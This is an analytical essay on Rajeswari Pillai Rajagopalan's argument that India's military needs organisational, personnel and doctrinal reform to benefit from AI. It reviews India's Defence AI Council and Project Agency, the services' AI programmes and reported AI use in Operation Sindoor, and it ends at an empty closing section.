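# Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan on India's adoption of artificial intelligence in defence

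## Rajagopalan and the bodies India created for military AI

Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan is an Indian security analyst who writes on nuclear weapons, outer space, China's armed forces and the military use of new technology. In 2023 she, Anit Mukherjee and Nishant Rajeev argued in the newspaper The Hindu that new technology does little for armed forces that keep their old organisation, personnel and doctrine (a military's agreed statement of how it fights and uses its equipment). Their term "emerging technologies" covered artificial intelligence (AI), cyber technology, unmanned systems and advanced computing.

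By then India had been setting up official bodies for military AI for five years. The defence ministry convened a task force in February 2018 to study military AI, and a year later it ordered the creation of two standing bodies: the Defence AI Council, which sets direction, and the Defence AI Project Agency, which carries out projects. Whether these amount to the kind of change that Rajagopalan and her co-authors wanted depends largely on their members and powers.

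### Her career and her writing on military AI

Rajagopalan has worked both inside and outside government. Her biography at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, where she now works, first lists a research post at the Institute of Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi. From 2003 to 2007 she was an assistant director at the National Security Council Secretariat, which supports the Indian government's top security forum. She then joined the Observer Research Foundation, a New Delhi think tank. An earlier World Economic Forum profile, *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan*, lists her as head of the foundation's nuclear and space policy initiative. She later directed its Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology.

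She returned to official work in 2018–19 as technical adviser to a United Nations expert group on preventing an arms race in outer space. In 2020 she co-chaired the group on "strategic technologies" for India's new science, technology and innovation policy. Her biography lists no seat on the AI task force, the council or the agency, so she writes about them as an outsider who knows the ministries.

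From 2018 to 2024, while India was building its military AI bodies, she also wrote a weekly column on Asian security for The Diplomat, an online magazine. The Diplomat's *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan* page lists her last dozen pieces there, from February to August 2024. One is about AI, specifically American restrictions on selling AI chips to China. The others cover topics such as submarines, undersea cables, a tunnel near the Chinese border and a missile test.

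In her longer work, Rajagopalan has dealt with military AI mostly as an editor. She was sole editor of a 2022 collection of essays, *Future Warfare and Technology*. Rajagopalan and Patil (2024) wrote the introduction to its successor, *Future Warfare and Critical Technologies*. The introduction treats AI as one of several technologies changing how wars are fought worldwide, and notes the dispute over weapons that pick their own targets. It does not discuss India's institutions, and her own chapter in the book is on China's nuclear forces.

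*Momentous Changes*, a July 2023 report on Indian defence reform, is closer to the subject. In the introduction, Mukherjee, Rajagopalan and Rajeev (2023) name AI alongside robotics and autonomous systems, but they give more room to China and to "jointness", the ability of the army, navy and air force to operate together. Another analyst, Shimona Mohan, wrote the report's chapter on AI, and the views in it are Mohan's.

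No solo piece by Rajagopalan on the task force, the council or the agency has turned up among her columns or her work for the Observer Research Foundation. Her only comment found so far on the council and the agency is the one in The Hindu, which she co-wrote with Mukherjee and Rajeev.

### The 2018 task force

The Department of Defence Production, the part of the defence ministry that oversees arms production in India, set up the task force. Its order, which the magazine FORCE quoted at the time, described AI as "essentially a dual use technology", useful for both economic growth and military superiority. The department appointed N. Chandrasekaran as chair. He ran Tata Sons, the holding company of one of India's largest business groups, and had no military post.

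The other members were National Cyber Security Coordinator Gulshan Rai, officers from the three services, the head of the state-owned electronics maker Bharat Electronics, and people from the space agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, universities and think tanks. Sources usually put the membership at 17, but FORCE counted 18.

Accounts also differ on when the task force began. The ministry later gave the date as March 2018, in a reply that Indian Defence Industries reproduced in *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*. That cannot be right, because a later ministry order refers to a founding order of 2 February 2018, and FII News reported in *Minister sets goals for Task Force* that the first meeting was on 10 February and the second on 28 April.

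The same FII News article lists eight goals for the task force. The goals followed a workshop that the defence minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, opened on 21 May. The task force was to establish a "tactical deterrent in the region", picture the weapons of the future, develop autonomous robots, strengthen cyber defence and help keep non-state actors in check. It was also to support peaceful and commercial uses of AI, reduce catastrophic risk, and improve how the forces collect, analyse and create data.

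The terms of reference required members to compare India with the United States, China, Japan, Germany and Russia, and to recommend how India could become a significant AI power in aviation, naval and land systems and in cyber, nuclear and biological warfare. Members had to cover both offensive and defensive needs, including ways of countering an enemy's AI, and the safety arrangements that AI would require inside the defence establishment. Because private companies were doing most AI work, members also had to propose ways of working with start-ups, including American ones. Finally, they had to address how much this would cost.

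According to FII News, the task force's members used their April meeting to discuss AI systems that learn what normal behaviour looks like from the data of a particular activity. The software learns how measurements usually vary together and flags departures from that pattern for a person to investigate. Its performance depends on the quality of the records it learns from, and in a military those records belong to the separate services. Data sharing was therefore a practical problem for the task force from its first months.

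India was already researching military AI. The junior defence minister, Subhash Bhamre, named four projects in a written answer to parliament on 21 March 2018, which the Ministry of Defence published as *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Two concerned networked operations, and one of these used image and video processing. The third managed and summarised intelligence reports, and the fourth was a system of cooperating robots. Bhamre expected AI to be useful in drones, robotics, decision support and logistics.

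### What one member hoped for

R. Shashank Reddy, then a research analyst at the think tank Carnegie India, published two articles while serving on the task force. They express his personal views, but they give a fair idea of what at least one member thought was holding India back.

The earlier article, Reddy's *How AI Can Help the Indian Armed Forces* (2018), set aside the argument over "killer robots" and identified three uses that the forces could adopt quickly: logistics, cyber operations and surveillance. Logistics was the easiest, because Indian companies already sold AI logistics systems to civilian customers and the military could draw on their expertise. Cyber attacks were coming too fast for people to handle unaided. Software could search drone footage for suspicious behaviour in hours, while human analysts took days. The American military was already using Project Maven for this.

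All three meant giving private firms sensitive military data, and India had no legal arrangement for that. Reddy wanted a "trust model", a set of rules that would let companies train systems on such data while protecting it, and thought drawing one up might be harder than adopting the technology.

The tone of *India Should Be Ready To Reap Military Potential Of AI* (July 2018) was less relaxed. Reddy wrote that India lagged well behind both the United States and China. Most of its universities could not match American or Chinese research, and it had no company like Google or Alibaba to pay for the most advanced work. It did have skilled people and a lively start-up scene. Reddy welcomed Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), a scheme the ministry had just launched to fund defence start-ups. But Reddy thought the rules for buying equipment were too rigid for a technology that changes this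 fast, and that India would need new ones.

Reddy, a member of the government's own task force, attributed the difficulty to procurement and data rules five years before Rajagopalan, Mukherjee and Rajeev published in The Hindu. Reddy said little about doctrine or how the services organise themselves, which Rajagopalan and her co-authors emphasise. But the idea that buying technology would not be enough came from within the task force as well as from outside critics.

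### The report and the order that followed

Chandrasekaran's group handed its report to Sitharaman on 30 June 2018. According to NDTV's *Report On AI Use For Military Superiority Submitted To Defence Minister* (2018), the group had consulted officers of the army, navy, air force and coast guard, the ordnance factories, and all the defence public sector undertakings, which are state-owned companies that make arms and equipment for India's forces. The ministry's later summary of the main recommendations, as reproduced by Indian Defence Industries, starts with making AI part of defence strategy, followed by the two new bodies and then a data management framework with an office and a designated officer to run it.

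The ministry issued a four-page order, *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019), a little over seven months later, on 8 February 2019. The order set the following membership.

| | Defence AI Council | Defence AI Project Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Defence minister | Secretary for defence production |
| Member secretary | Secretary for defence production | Additional secretary for defence production |
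| Armed forces | Chiefs of the army, navy and air force; chief of the Integrated Defence Staff | Three representatives of the service headquarters; representatives of the Integrated Defence Staff |
| State research and industry | Secretary of the Defence Research and Development Organisation | Representatives of that organisation and of the state-owned arms makers |
| Other officials | Defence secretary; the ministry's financial adviser; National Cyber Security Coordinator | None |
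| From outside government | "Eminent representatives" of industry and academia | The same |

The Integrated Defence Staff is the headquarters that works across the three services. When the ministry drew up this list, India had no Chief of Defence Staff, a single senior officer with a mandate to promote jointness. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the post only in August 2019, as Mukherjee and colleagues recount.

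The council's job is to provide guidance. It is meant to make AI part of defence strategy, advise on partnerships with industry, review proposals for acquiring technology and start-ups, and monitor whether the forces use AI ethically and safely. It also has to deal with "issues related to data sharing". The order requires it to meet twice a year, and more often when needed. That schedule is reasonable for a minister and three service chiefs, but it means other people must do nearly all the work.

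The agency's ten duties resemble those of a project office. It chooses the common software and hardware on which defence organisations are to build their AI, and sets standards for developing and delivering projects. It ranks proposed uses by priority and releases money as projects reach their milestones. It reviews whether projects are on time and on budget, how finished systems will be extended to more users, and whether there will be enough trained people to build and run them. It also writes policy on intellectual property and on how the ministry selects and contracts with private partners.

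As the order describes it, however, the agency is a committee. Its head serves ex officio, its members represent other organisations, and the order does not mention full-time staff. The secretary for defence production chairs the agency and is member secretary of the council that guides it, which should make it easy to pass decisions down. This arrangement also puts the department responsible for production in charge of running military AI, while the services, which will have to use the results, are members.

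The order assigns much of what Reddy had asked for as future work. It gives data sharing to the council and contracts with industry to the agency, but contains neither a trust model nor a new purchasing rule. It is more specific about personnel. All defence training centres must offer AI courses, and the service headquarters are to pick candidates for diplomas, master's degrees and doctorates. The ministry set aside yearly funds for the agency and told each service to do the same. It also told every organisation under it to build AI, a "force multiplier", into its strategy. The order sets no deadline for this and does not use the word "doctrine".

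Some news reports date the council to 2022, but the order shows that this is wrong. The law firm Economic Laws Practice summarised the order for clients on 13 February 2019, in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Indian Defence Services* (2019). Joshi (2026), in *AI in Modern Warfare*, a survey for the Observer Research Foundation, also places both bodies in February 2019. The confusion may come from a parliamentary reply of 1 August 2022, which the government's Press Information Bureau released as *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022). In it, another junior defence minister, Ajay Bhatt, said that the council "has been set up" but gave no date, so readers could easily have assumed it was new.

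### Where DRDO and the state companies fit

The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), which is the government's military research body, and the state-owned arms makers do much of the technical work. Both are older than the council and the agency. According to Bhatt's reply, DRDO has three laboratories devoted to AI and related fields, the best known being the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Bengaluru, and AI groups in all its system laboratories. The arms makers turn designs into products. Each has an AI roadmap, a plan of projects to develop, which Joshi dates to August 2019, six months after the order.

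DRDO has a seat on the council and representatives on the agency. The state companies have representatives only on the agency. Start-ups have no reserved place on either, though the ministry could presumably choose a founder as one of its "eminent representatives" of industry.

It is less clear how far the agency can direct any of them. India's Ministry of Defence gave it power to set standards and review delivery, but the order uses the word "collaborate" for its dealings with DRDO, the service headquarters and the state companies. By 2022 DRDO's projects also had their own AI framework and guidelines, according to the Press Information Bureau release. The order does not specify whose view would prevail if a laboratory and the agency disagreed about a standard. The dispute would presumably go to the council, where the head of DRDO and the secretary for defence production both sit.

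## Her argument that technology needs new organisation, doctrine and people

In "A renewed focus on emerging technologies", an article in The Hindu, Rajagopalan, Mukherjee and Rajeev described the ministry's AI efforts, which by 2023 included the council, the agency and projects in the services, as well-intentioned. But they argued that technology is not "plug and play", and that the forces would get little out of new systems without changes in organisation and doctrine.

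They named three shortcomings: India's armed services work poorly together, military careers favour generalists, and secrecy keeps military data away from civilians. None of these is specific to AI, which is partly why a new AI committee cannot remove them.

Others in New Delhi were making similar arguments that year. Akshat Upadhyay, writing for the Observer Research Foundation in February 2023, wanted structural changes in the forces and people in the ranks who understood new technology and had the imagination to use it. Five other analysts wrote in an April 2023 report for the foundation that "technology by itself hardly wins wars". The Hindu article's specific diagnosis is more useful than this general thesis.

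### China and the "technology-centric" force

The urgency comes from China, whose troops fought India's in June 2020 in the Galwan valley in Ladakh, on the two countries' disputed Himalayan border. Shruti Pandalai, a contributor to *Momentous Changes*, calls it the first bloodshed between the two armies there in over 40 years. In the report's introduction, Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the border agreements of 1993, 1996 and 2012 no longer keep the peace. China has grown so much stronger that it can try to coerce India, and they think only a better military balance across the Himalaya will deter it. India has moved troops from the Pakistani border to the Chinese one, and new technology is part of the same effort.

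The Observer Research Foundation's *ORF-RSIS Special Report Launch* (2023), the announcement of an event on 18 July, describes the crisis and the defence reforms of 2019 as two "unrelated" causes. Rajagopalan moderated the panel on emerging technologies at that event, where one of the two talks was on responsible AI.

The editors expect new technology to make the forces faster, longer-ranged and more lethal, and to let them change from a "personnel-intensive" organisation into a "technology-centric" one. Their sentence "Translating capacity into capability is now the pertinent issue" is the closest to the argument in The Hindu. They do not define the two words, but in ordinary military usage capacity is what a force has and capability is what it can do with it. A force with a thousand drones has capacity, and it has capability if it can use them to spot a column of trucks at night and get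 the column's position to a gun battery before it moves.

The introduction is more favourable to the government than the article in The Hindu. The editors credit Modi's government with taking up reform "in a serious manner". Read alone, the introduction seems to treat technology as plug and play, as if acquiring it will itself allow the shift to a technology-centred force. The line about capacity qualifies this, and the article explains what the qualification means.

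Some of the report's other contributors are more pessimistic. Amit Gupta, for example, judged the air force's doctrine to be, in the editors' words, "largely speculative", because the service lacks the aircraft and money to carry it out. If Gupta is right, the air force's problem is the reverse of the one Rajagopalan and her co-authors describe, because its doctrine is ahead of its equipment.

### Three services, three sets of data

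Weak jointness is the oldest of the three complaints. After the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, a group of ministers recommended appointing a Chief of Defence Staff. Mukherjee and colleagues write that governments held back for 20 years because politicians were nervous and parts of the bureaucracy, including the air force, resisted. The first Chief of Defence Staff had orders to create joint theatre commands, each putting army, navy and air units under one commander. In mid-2023 these commands did not yet exist, and the services still disagreed sharply about whether they were needed.

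Air Vice Marshal Anil Golani, another contributor, wrote that officers' loyalty to their own service affects planning even inside the Department of Military Affairs, which the government created to bring the military into the ministry's decisions. Golani agreed that jointness is weak but had doubts about theatre commands as a remedy, at least in any form that neglects air power.

The damage to AI is fairly direct. Models learn from examples, and if the services do not share theirs, each trains its models on a fraction of what India has. The services may also record the same thing differently. One may log a "truck" where another logs a "logistics vehicle", or they may use different map grids or have clocks that differ by a few seconds. Someone then has to reconcile the records by hand before software can combine them. A model that works well on one service's cameras may also do badly on another's,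 because the height, angle and resolution of the pictures differ. The likely result is three modest systems that do the same job and cannot be used to check one another.

Rajagopalan, Mukherjee and Rajeev propose interoperability as the remedy, meaning that the services' equipment and units can exchange information and act on it. This is a smaller demand than theatre commands, because the services could keep their separate chains of command and still agree on a common format for times and places. The agency has the power to choose common software and hardware, which gives the services an official body through which to make that agreement.

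A common format would not be enough. AI systems have to be linked "not only technologically but organizationally and operationally", wrote Michael Raska, a specialist in military innovation at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, in *The AI Wave in Military Affairs*, a chapter for a December 2021 symposium in Japan. Data has to pass between the services in real time, so somebody needs the authority to make an unwilling headquarters hand it over.

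India had a model for this. *Momentous Changes* notes that the government created agencies belonging to all three services for cyber and space operations. The government instead put the production department in charge of AI.

### Specialists and the officers who move on

The second complaint in The Hindu is that India's military personnel system favours generalists, officers who have held many kinds of post. There is good reason to favour them, because a general has to understand infantry, supply, intelligence and politics, and someone who has spent 20 years working with databases may not.

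AI projects suffer when officers change posts, because the work takes a long time and is never quite finished. A team has to define the task, gather and label the data, test the system in the field, work out why it fails, and train it again. Much of what the team learns is never written down. An officer might find out that a certain sensor gives useless readings in heavy rain, or that one unit's reports are always a day late. When that officer moves to a new post, the successor has to find it all out again. Meanwhile, the contractor knows the system better than the customer does, which makes it hard for the customer to judge whether the product works.

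Rajagopalan and her co-authors want longer tenures and promotion paths for specialists. Each measure depends on the other. If the services keep an officer in a technical post for six years but still promote those with the widest experience, they penalise the officer for specialising, and the ablest will avoid such posts. If they create senior technical ranks but still move people every couple of years, they will fill those ranks with people who know a little about many systems.

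This goes further than the training the ministry ordered in 2019. Courses and degrees produce more people who know the subject, but they do not stop the system from posting someone with a new PhD to an unrelated job.

The co-authors would also bring technical experts into the ministry itself, for much the same reason that they want specialist officers. Officials who approve a purchase without understanding the product must rely on the service that wants it or the company that sells it. The 2018 task force included outside experts, but only as advisers and only for a few months.

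### Secrecy

Their third complaint is that secrecy keeps data from the civilians who could use it. Reddy's 2018 "trust model" was meant to solve this, but five years later Rajagopalan, Mukherjee and Rajeev were still asking for a way to share data with safeguards.

Without real data, engineers use substitutes such as public images, footage from civilian roads or simulated scenes. A model trained on those can perform well in a demonstration and fail in the field, where the light, the terrain and the enemy's camouflage are different. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing a product, so the forces can rely only on their own assessment and the seller's to judge whether it works.

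The military has reasons to be careful about sharing data, however. An enemy who obtained surveillance footage could learn where the cameras are and, worse, which areas they miss. Raska's chapter also describes the danger of adversarial machine learning, in which an opponent feeds an AI system false data so that it draws wrong conclusions. The more people who handle the training data, the more chances a spy has to copy or corrupt it. These risks weigh against open release, but much less against the controlled sharing that the co-authors propose. A ministry could give security clearance to a firm's engineers and have them work at a government site that the data never leaves. It could also remove place names and coordinates first, although engineers need the coordinates for some tasks.

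In their editors' introduction to *Momentous Changes*, Mukherjee and colleagues list subjects that the report does not cover, including military education, the lack of procedures for declassifying records, and the "inexplicable neglect" of a proposed National Defence University. These subjects are close to the complaints about specialists and secrecy. The report therefore offers a good deal of evidence on jointness but much less on those two complaints, for which the newspaper article is the main source.

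### An illustration: watching a border valley

This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose the army wants software to warn of intrusions along a stretch of the Chinese border. Its ground cameras record 10,000 moving objects a month, of which ten are intrusions and the rest are herders, animals and ordinary traffic. The software detects nine of the intrusions and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the other objects, or about 100 a month. The duty officer gets about 109 alarms a month, only nine of them real, and will probably soon stop paying attention.

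Air force drones photograph the same valley. If the software can check each alarm against the drone pictures, it might discard nine in ten of the false alarms and confirm eight of the nine real ones. The officer would then get about 18 alarms, eight of them real, which is a manageable number. The software would also miss one more intrusion, and the gain would shrink if the same fog obscures the view of both sets of cameras. The improvement comes entirely from jointness, and it disappears if the two services' clocks and map references do not match or if the air force takes two days to release its pictures.

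A private firm's engineers build the software. If secrecy bars them from the border footage, they may have to train it on lowland road traffic, and the false alarm rate might rise from 1 to 5 per cent. That would be 500 false alarms a month, too many for the system to be workable even with the second check. If engineers with security clearance can use the border footage at an army site, they might be able to keep the rate down.

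When it snows, vehicles look different, the herders have moved to lower ground, and the alarms go wrong in new ways. An officer who watched the system through the previous winter can tell the engineers which errors are familiar, but that knowledge is lost if the officer left in the autumn.

Doctrine is needed for the last step, responding to an alarm. The services have to agree beforehand whether an alarm leads to a patrol, another drone flight or a telephone call, and who decides. On a border where a patrol can start a fight, the army would be unwise to leave the decision to whoever is on duty.

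### Collaborative defence

Rajagopalan, Mukherjee and Rajeev want the military to work with scientists, entrepreneurs and industry to adopt new technology, which they call "collaborative defence", a term borrowed from Raska. Their proposals on data sharing and on technocrats are both meant to bring civilian knowledge into an organisation that has kept it out.

Raska's reasoning in *The AI Wave in Military Affairs* supports the phrase, though the chapter does not use it. Big arms companies developed most military technology in earlier decades, but commercial firms develop AI first and armed forces adapt it afterwards. A military that deals only with its traditional suppliers has no access to much of the best work. Raska adds that this shift gives smaller powers such as Singapore, South Korea and Israel a chance to excel in particular niches.

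India fits this picture imperfectly because, as Reddy had pointed out, it lacked a Google or an Alibaba. Collaboration would therefore have to include foreign companies or a large number of small ones. In their chapter of *Momentous Changes*, Raj Shukla and Rudra Chaudhuri see promise in an Indian-American technology initiative that encourages private firms from both countries to work together. The editors included their view to see whether India could do the same with other partners.

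### Is it a fad?

Rajagopalan and her two co-authors also did not accept the objection, made popular by the war in Ukraine, that emerging technologies were a fad. Sceptics could draw that conclusion because artillery and infantry were doing much of the fighting there.

History partly supports the sceptics. Raska's chapter describes four decades of predictions that information technology would transform war, during which militaries mostly made small improvements to what they already had. The predictions nearly always promised more than the technology, organisations and budgets could deliver. Raska still thinks AI is different, because great-power rivalry is driving its development, so much of it comes from commercial firms, and it changes people's role in combat.

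The war in Ukraine also supports the point about organisation. Raska noted in RSIS's *The Future of Digital Warfare* (2022) that Russia had trouble using its advanced systems after a decade of supposed modernisation. Raska concluded that AI would require militaries to re-engineer their command systems, strategy and doctrine. On this reading, Russia had what the Indian editors call capacity without capability.

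Later experience has weakened the sceptics' case. Ukrainian soldiers first used drones to support reconnaissance and artillery fire, then found that they could offset Russia's advantage in men, armour and guns, according to RSIS (2025). Some of the most successful units deliberately recruited gamers, civilian technologists and software developers. This is close to what Rajagopalan, Mukherjee and Rajeev had recommended, though it came about differently. In *How to Train a Drone Warrior, with Lessons from Ukraine*, Raska (2025) argues that such innovation spreads through networks of inventive practitioners rather than through orders from above. Longer tenures, promotion paths and technocrats in the ministry all have to be ordered from the top, and although these changes could make room for inventive junior officers, they would not produce such officers.

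### The missing figure

Neither the article in The Hindu nor the editors' introduction gives a figure for what India spends on military AI. This matters because a lack of money would cause many of the same problems as bad organisation. A service with no budget for data storage will not share data, and one that cannot match private salaries will lose its specialists whatever its promotion rules are. Raska lists sustained funding, expertise and institutional agility as conditions of success. Rajagopalan and her co-authors make a good case that money alone would not be enough, but without a figure readers cannot tell how much of the delay comes from bad organisation and how much from a small budget.

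## The ministry's and the services' case for their record

Rajagopalan, Mukherjee and Rajeev called India's military AI efforts well-intentioned. Ministers and officers claim much more, in separate speeches, interviews and replies to parliament. Their combined case is that India began much later than the United States and China but moved quickly. Within 18 months of convening the task force, it had a council, an agency and a plan for its state-owned arms makers. Three years later it had dozens of products to show, and in May 2025 its army used AI in combat. These dates are accurate, but it is harder to establish how well the AI works and how many units have it.

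### Seventy projects and 75 products

By August 2022 the defence public sector undertakings had completed 40 of the 70 AI projects then listed in their 2019 roadmap, according to a statement by Bhatt reported by OpenGov Asia. Another ministry reply, reproduced by Indian Defence Industries, gave 26 of 61, so the list apparently grew as the companies worked through it. Forty projects in three years is a respectable pace for companies that mostly make ships, vehicles and electronics. But the figures don't show what counted as complete, and a company could finish a project by delivering a single working prototype.

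Three weeks before Bhatt's statement, on 11 July 2022, the ministry held its first "AI in Defence" symposium in New Delhi. Rajnath Singh, who had succeeded Sitharaman as defence minister, launched 75 AI products there. According to the ministry's account on Singh's website, the services, DRDO, the state companies, start-ups and private industry developed them over four years. The categories included logistics, cyber security, simulators and lethal autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, the ministry's senior civil servant, said more than 100 other projects were in development.

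The organisers chose three products from the state companies to show on screen. Bharat Electronics had made software that transcribes and analyses speech, which could turn hours of recorded radio traffic into searchable text for analysts. Bharat Earth Movers had made a monitor that detects driver fatigue. The third product, from the shipbuilder Garden Reach, examines X-rays of welds. A warship has many welded joints, and a crack or gas bubble inside one appears only as a faint mark that a tired inspector can miss.

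These are sensible uses of AI, and the ministry picked them because civilian customers might buy them too. They are also easy cases, because a shipyard owns its weld pictures and a driver's face can be observed in the cab. Neither product needs one service to share data with another or an officer to stay in a post for six years. Their success would not weaken the argument in The Hindu, which is about systems that need both.

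### The army's 45 technologies

The article in The Hindu named programmes in each service, starting with the army's 45 "niche technologies". According to Banerjee, the army chief, General Manoj Pande, had said on 26 October 2023 that the army had identified these and was running 120 Indian projects. Not all of them involve AI. He gave the same two numbers in April 2024, according to ThePrint's *Conventional military force no more deciding factor, says Army chief*. An interview with the army chief in Aviation & Defence Universe that year reported that the army was pursuing 51 projects with start-ups through iDEX, of which four had reached a signed contract that year.

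The army has also opened two AI centres. The first opened at its telecommunications college in Madhya Pradesh in January 2022, and by that August it was overseeing more than 140 deployments of new technology, according to OpenGov Asia. The second, an incubation centre in Bengaluru, opened in December 2024. Army personnel manage it, and Bharat Electronics provides the infrastructure. Machinist's *Indian Army launches AI incubation centre in Bengaluru* (2024) lists the centre's subjects as predictive maintenance, surveillance, decision support and autonomous platforms. The centre's computer runs at one petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second. That is enough to train small specialised models, but if the figure refers to the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, one top-end Nvidia chip of the time could match it.

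Drone swarms are the army's best example of a display that led to a purchase. The army flew a swarm of 75 drones at its annual parade in New Delhi in 2021, and in February 2023 it acquired its first offensive swarm, which the Bengaluru start-up NewSpace Research and Technologies helped develop. According to Joshi, the drones carry munitions, can reportedly hit targets at least 50 km inside enemy territory, and can home in on moving armour, artillery positions and bunkers. Buying a swarm about two years after the display, with a start-up as partner, is quick for any defence ministry.

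### The air force and the navy

The air force opened an AI centre at its Rajokri station in New Delhi on 10 July 2022, the day before the ministry's symposium, under its UDAAN programme (Unit for Digitisation, Automation, Artificial Intelligence and Application Networking). The ministry's release, reproduced in Indian Bureaucracy's *AI Centre of Excellence (Coe) launched by IAF*, describes a platform for analysing large data sets that runs on servers with graphics processors, which do most AI computing.

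Brahmand's *IAF sets up in-house AI Centre of Excellence* (2023) reported that an officer at an air show in February 2023 said the air force had built the whole system itself, "without seeking any external assistance". The officer evidently meant this as praise, but Rajagopalan and her co-authors wanted nearly the opposite, collaboration with scientists and entrepreneurs. Building in-house does, however, keep the expertise inside the service.

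Results from the centre are harder to find. In an interview with FORCE, *Chief of Air Staff Air Chief Marshal Vivek Ram Chaudhari*, the air force chief said the service was "in the process of" bringing AI into surveillance, command and control, campaign planning, maintenance, administration and forecasts of how long the force could keep fighting. Jha (2024), writing in March, still described the centre as "slated" to work on advanced applications. Joshi adds that the air force has developed programmes to identify enemy aircraft and predict what they will do, and has contracted the Delhi company Veda Aeronautics for 200 AI-powered swarm drones.

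For the navy, The Hindu named a roadmap for unmanned systems and project Swavlamban, which means self-reliance. Swavlamban has become a regular seminar where the navy and Indian companies present new equipment, and India Education Diary's *INDIAN NAVY'S FLAGSHIP EVENT SWAVLAMBAN 2026 TO FOCUS ON EMERGING TECHNOLOGIES* (2026) announced the fifth edition in October. The navy's drive to buy Indian technology had produced purchase approvals of more than 35 billion rupees and signed contracts of more than 19 billion by October 2026, according to Anish Kumar's *Indian Navy Expands Indigenisation Drive, Contracts Cross Rs 1,900 Crore* (2026). The signed contracts are worth over half the approvals, which is a better sign of progress than a list of launches.

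It is not clear how much of that money is for AI. The drive also covers quantum positioning and directed-energy weapons, and the item closest to the unmanned roadmap is a class of extra-large autonomous underwater vehicles. Naval leaders have also made statements of intent about AI. Prokerala's *Naval Commanders' Conference 2026 ends with call for high operational preparedness* (2026) reported that commanders who met from 29 September to 1 October 2026 discussed "the absorption of AI" and the growing role of uncrewed systems. Nagaland Post's *We seek development in all domains, air, sea to AI* (2026) reported that the navy's vice chief told reporters that month that the service was working to strengthen itself in every field from air and underwater operations to AI.

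### AI in Operation Sindoor

The army's claims about combat are more specific. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Kashmir. In early May India attacked militant sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir in a campaign it called Operation Sindoor, and the fighting stopped on 10 May. Five months later Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the fighting, told reporters in Delhi how the army had used AI. The army brought together 23 applications, according to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*.

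The main job was finding Pakistani guns and missile units. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* gives the fullest account of the method. For 26 years the army had recorded Pakistani radio emissions and their frequencies, along with where each piece of equipment had moved and which unit it served. Radios and radars can be detected when they transmit, and if a signal matches an old record, an analyst can identify the unit probably sending it and where that unit usually goes. A model can do this for many signals at once, and live feeds from drones, radars and satellites then narrow the position.

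ThePrint quotes Sahni as naming two systems in particular among the tools that improved coordination. Trinetra gives commanders at different levels the same picture of the battlefield, and the army has linked it to Project Sanjay, its network for combining reports from ground and air sensors. The Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System, or ECAS, identifies threats and ranks them. But News Arena India describes ECAS in the future tense, saying it "will" identify threats, and reports separately that the army modified an existing electronic intelligence application during the fighting. This could be an earlier version of ECAS or a different program, but in either case the army adapted the software within days.

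Weather forecasts helped the artillery. Wind can push a long-range shell off target, so gunners need to know the wind over enemy territory as well as over their own. The army and the India Meteorological Department built Anuman 2.0, which forecast conditions up to 200 km away, according to ANI. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) reports Sahni as saying that it forecast 72 hours ahead, while ThePrint reports him as saying 48. Rediff also describes small language models that helped summarise the previous three hours of fighting, and heat maps at the joint control centre that showed where resources were most needed.

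Headlines reported a figure of 94 per cent. Sahni used it for how accurately the system located equipment, but ThePrint's summary attached it to "pinpoint targeting", which makes it sound like the share of shots that hit. It might mean that 94 of every 100 positions the system marked held the gun it predicted, or that the system found 94 of every 100 guns present. The second would be far more impressive, because a system can score well on the first by marking only the obvious guns. The reports of the briefing also left out the number of positions, how close a location had to be to count as correct, and how the army checked.

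Sahni was more cautious when asked whether AI had located enemy infantry. The general said the army had used "reasonably assured models" along with satellite tracking and live feeds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says*. His caution makes sense because an infantry section gives off far fewer signals than a radar.

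The Tribune also reports that the navy and air force can use the same data. Sahni's account, as published, establishes only that they had access to it. If they used it during the fighting, that would be the best answer yet to the complaint that the services keep their data to themselves.

### Project Ekam and the 2026 summit

Sahni also promised that a large language model made for the military would be ready in about six months. Project Ekam, which Singh launched on 28 November 2025, came first. It grew out of a request by the army's information systems directorate for "AI as a Service", set out in iDEX's *AI as a Service along with Infra Setup*. The directorate wanted one platform where users across the army could use AI tools, instead of each office building its own.

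Ekam is a platform for running AI models. It can host open-source and Indian models and adapt them to military vocabulary, doctrine and data, according to *Sashakt, Surakshit and Viksit Bharat goal aimed at building a nation*, on Rajnath Singh's website. Indian Masterminds describes it as "air-gapped", or cut off from outside networks. This helps with the secrecy problem, because the army can use an outside firm's model without sending the firm its data. On the same day, Singh launched an AI handbook for commanders and an application that predicts landslides, floods and avalanches.

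The army exhibited Ekam at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its other exhibits included a program that marks trainees' work, a face-recognition system, a deepfake detector and SAM-UN, which combines maps and reports for peacekeeping missions. Aviation & Defence Universe's *Indian Army showcases dual use AI technologies at India AI Summit* describes the exhibits as applications "in use". In a speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, deputy chief of the Integrated Defence Staff, named other applications closer to the fighting: Sama Drishti, which shows commanders the battlefield, and Shakti and Akash Teer, which connect the sensors that find a target to the weapons that fire at it. Chandrika Kaushik, a director general at DRDO, told NDTV in *'Human Brain Would...'*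 that India already used AI for surveillance and target detection.

The ministry has since gone further towards a common system. In October 2026 the Integrated Defence Staff signed a memorandum with the Indian company Sarvam to give the army, navy and air force the same AI models and mapping systems, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026). The memorandum is an agreement to start work, but it runs through a joint headquarters, which is close to what the critics had asked for.

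### What outsiders can check

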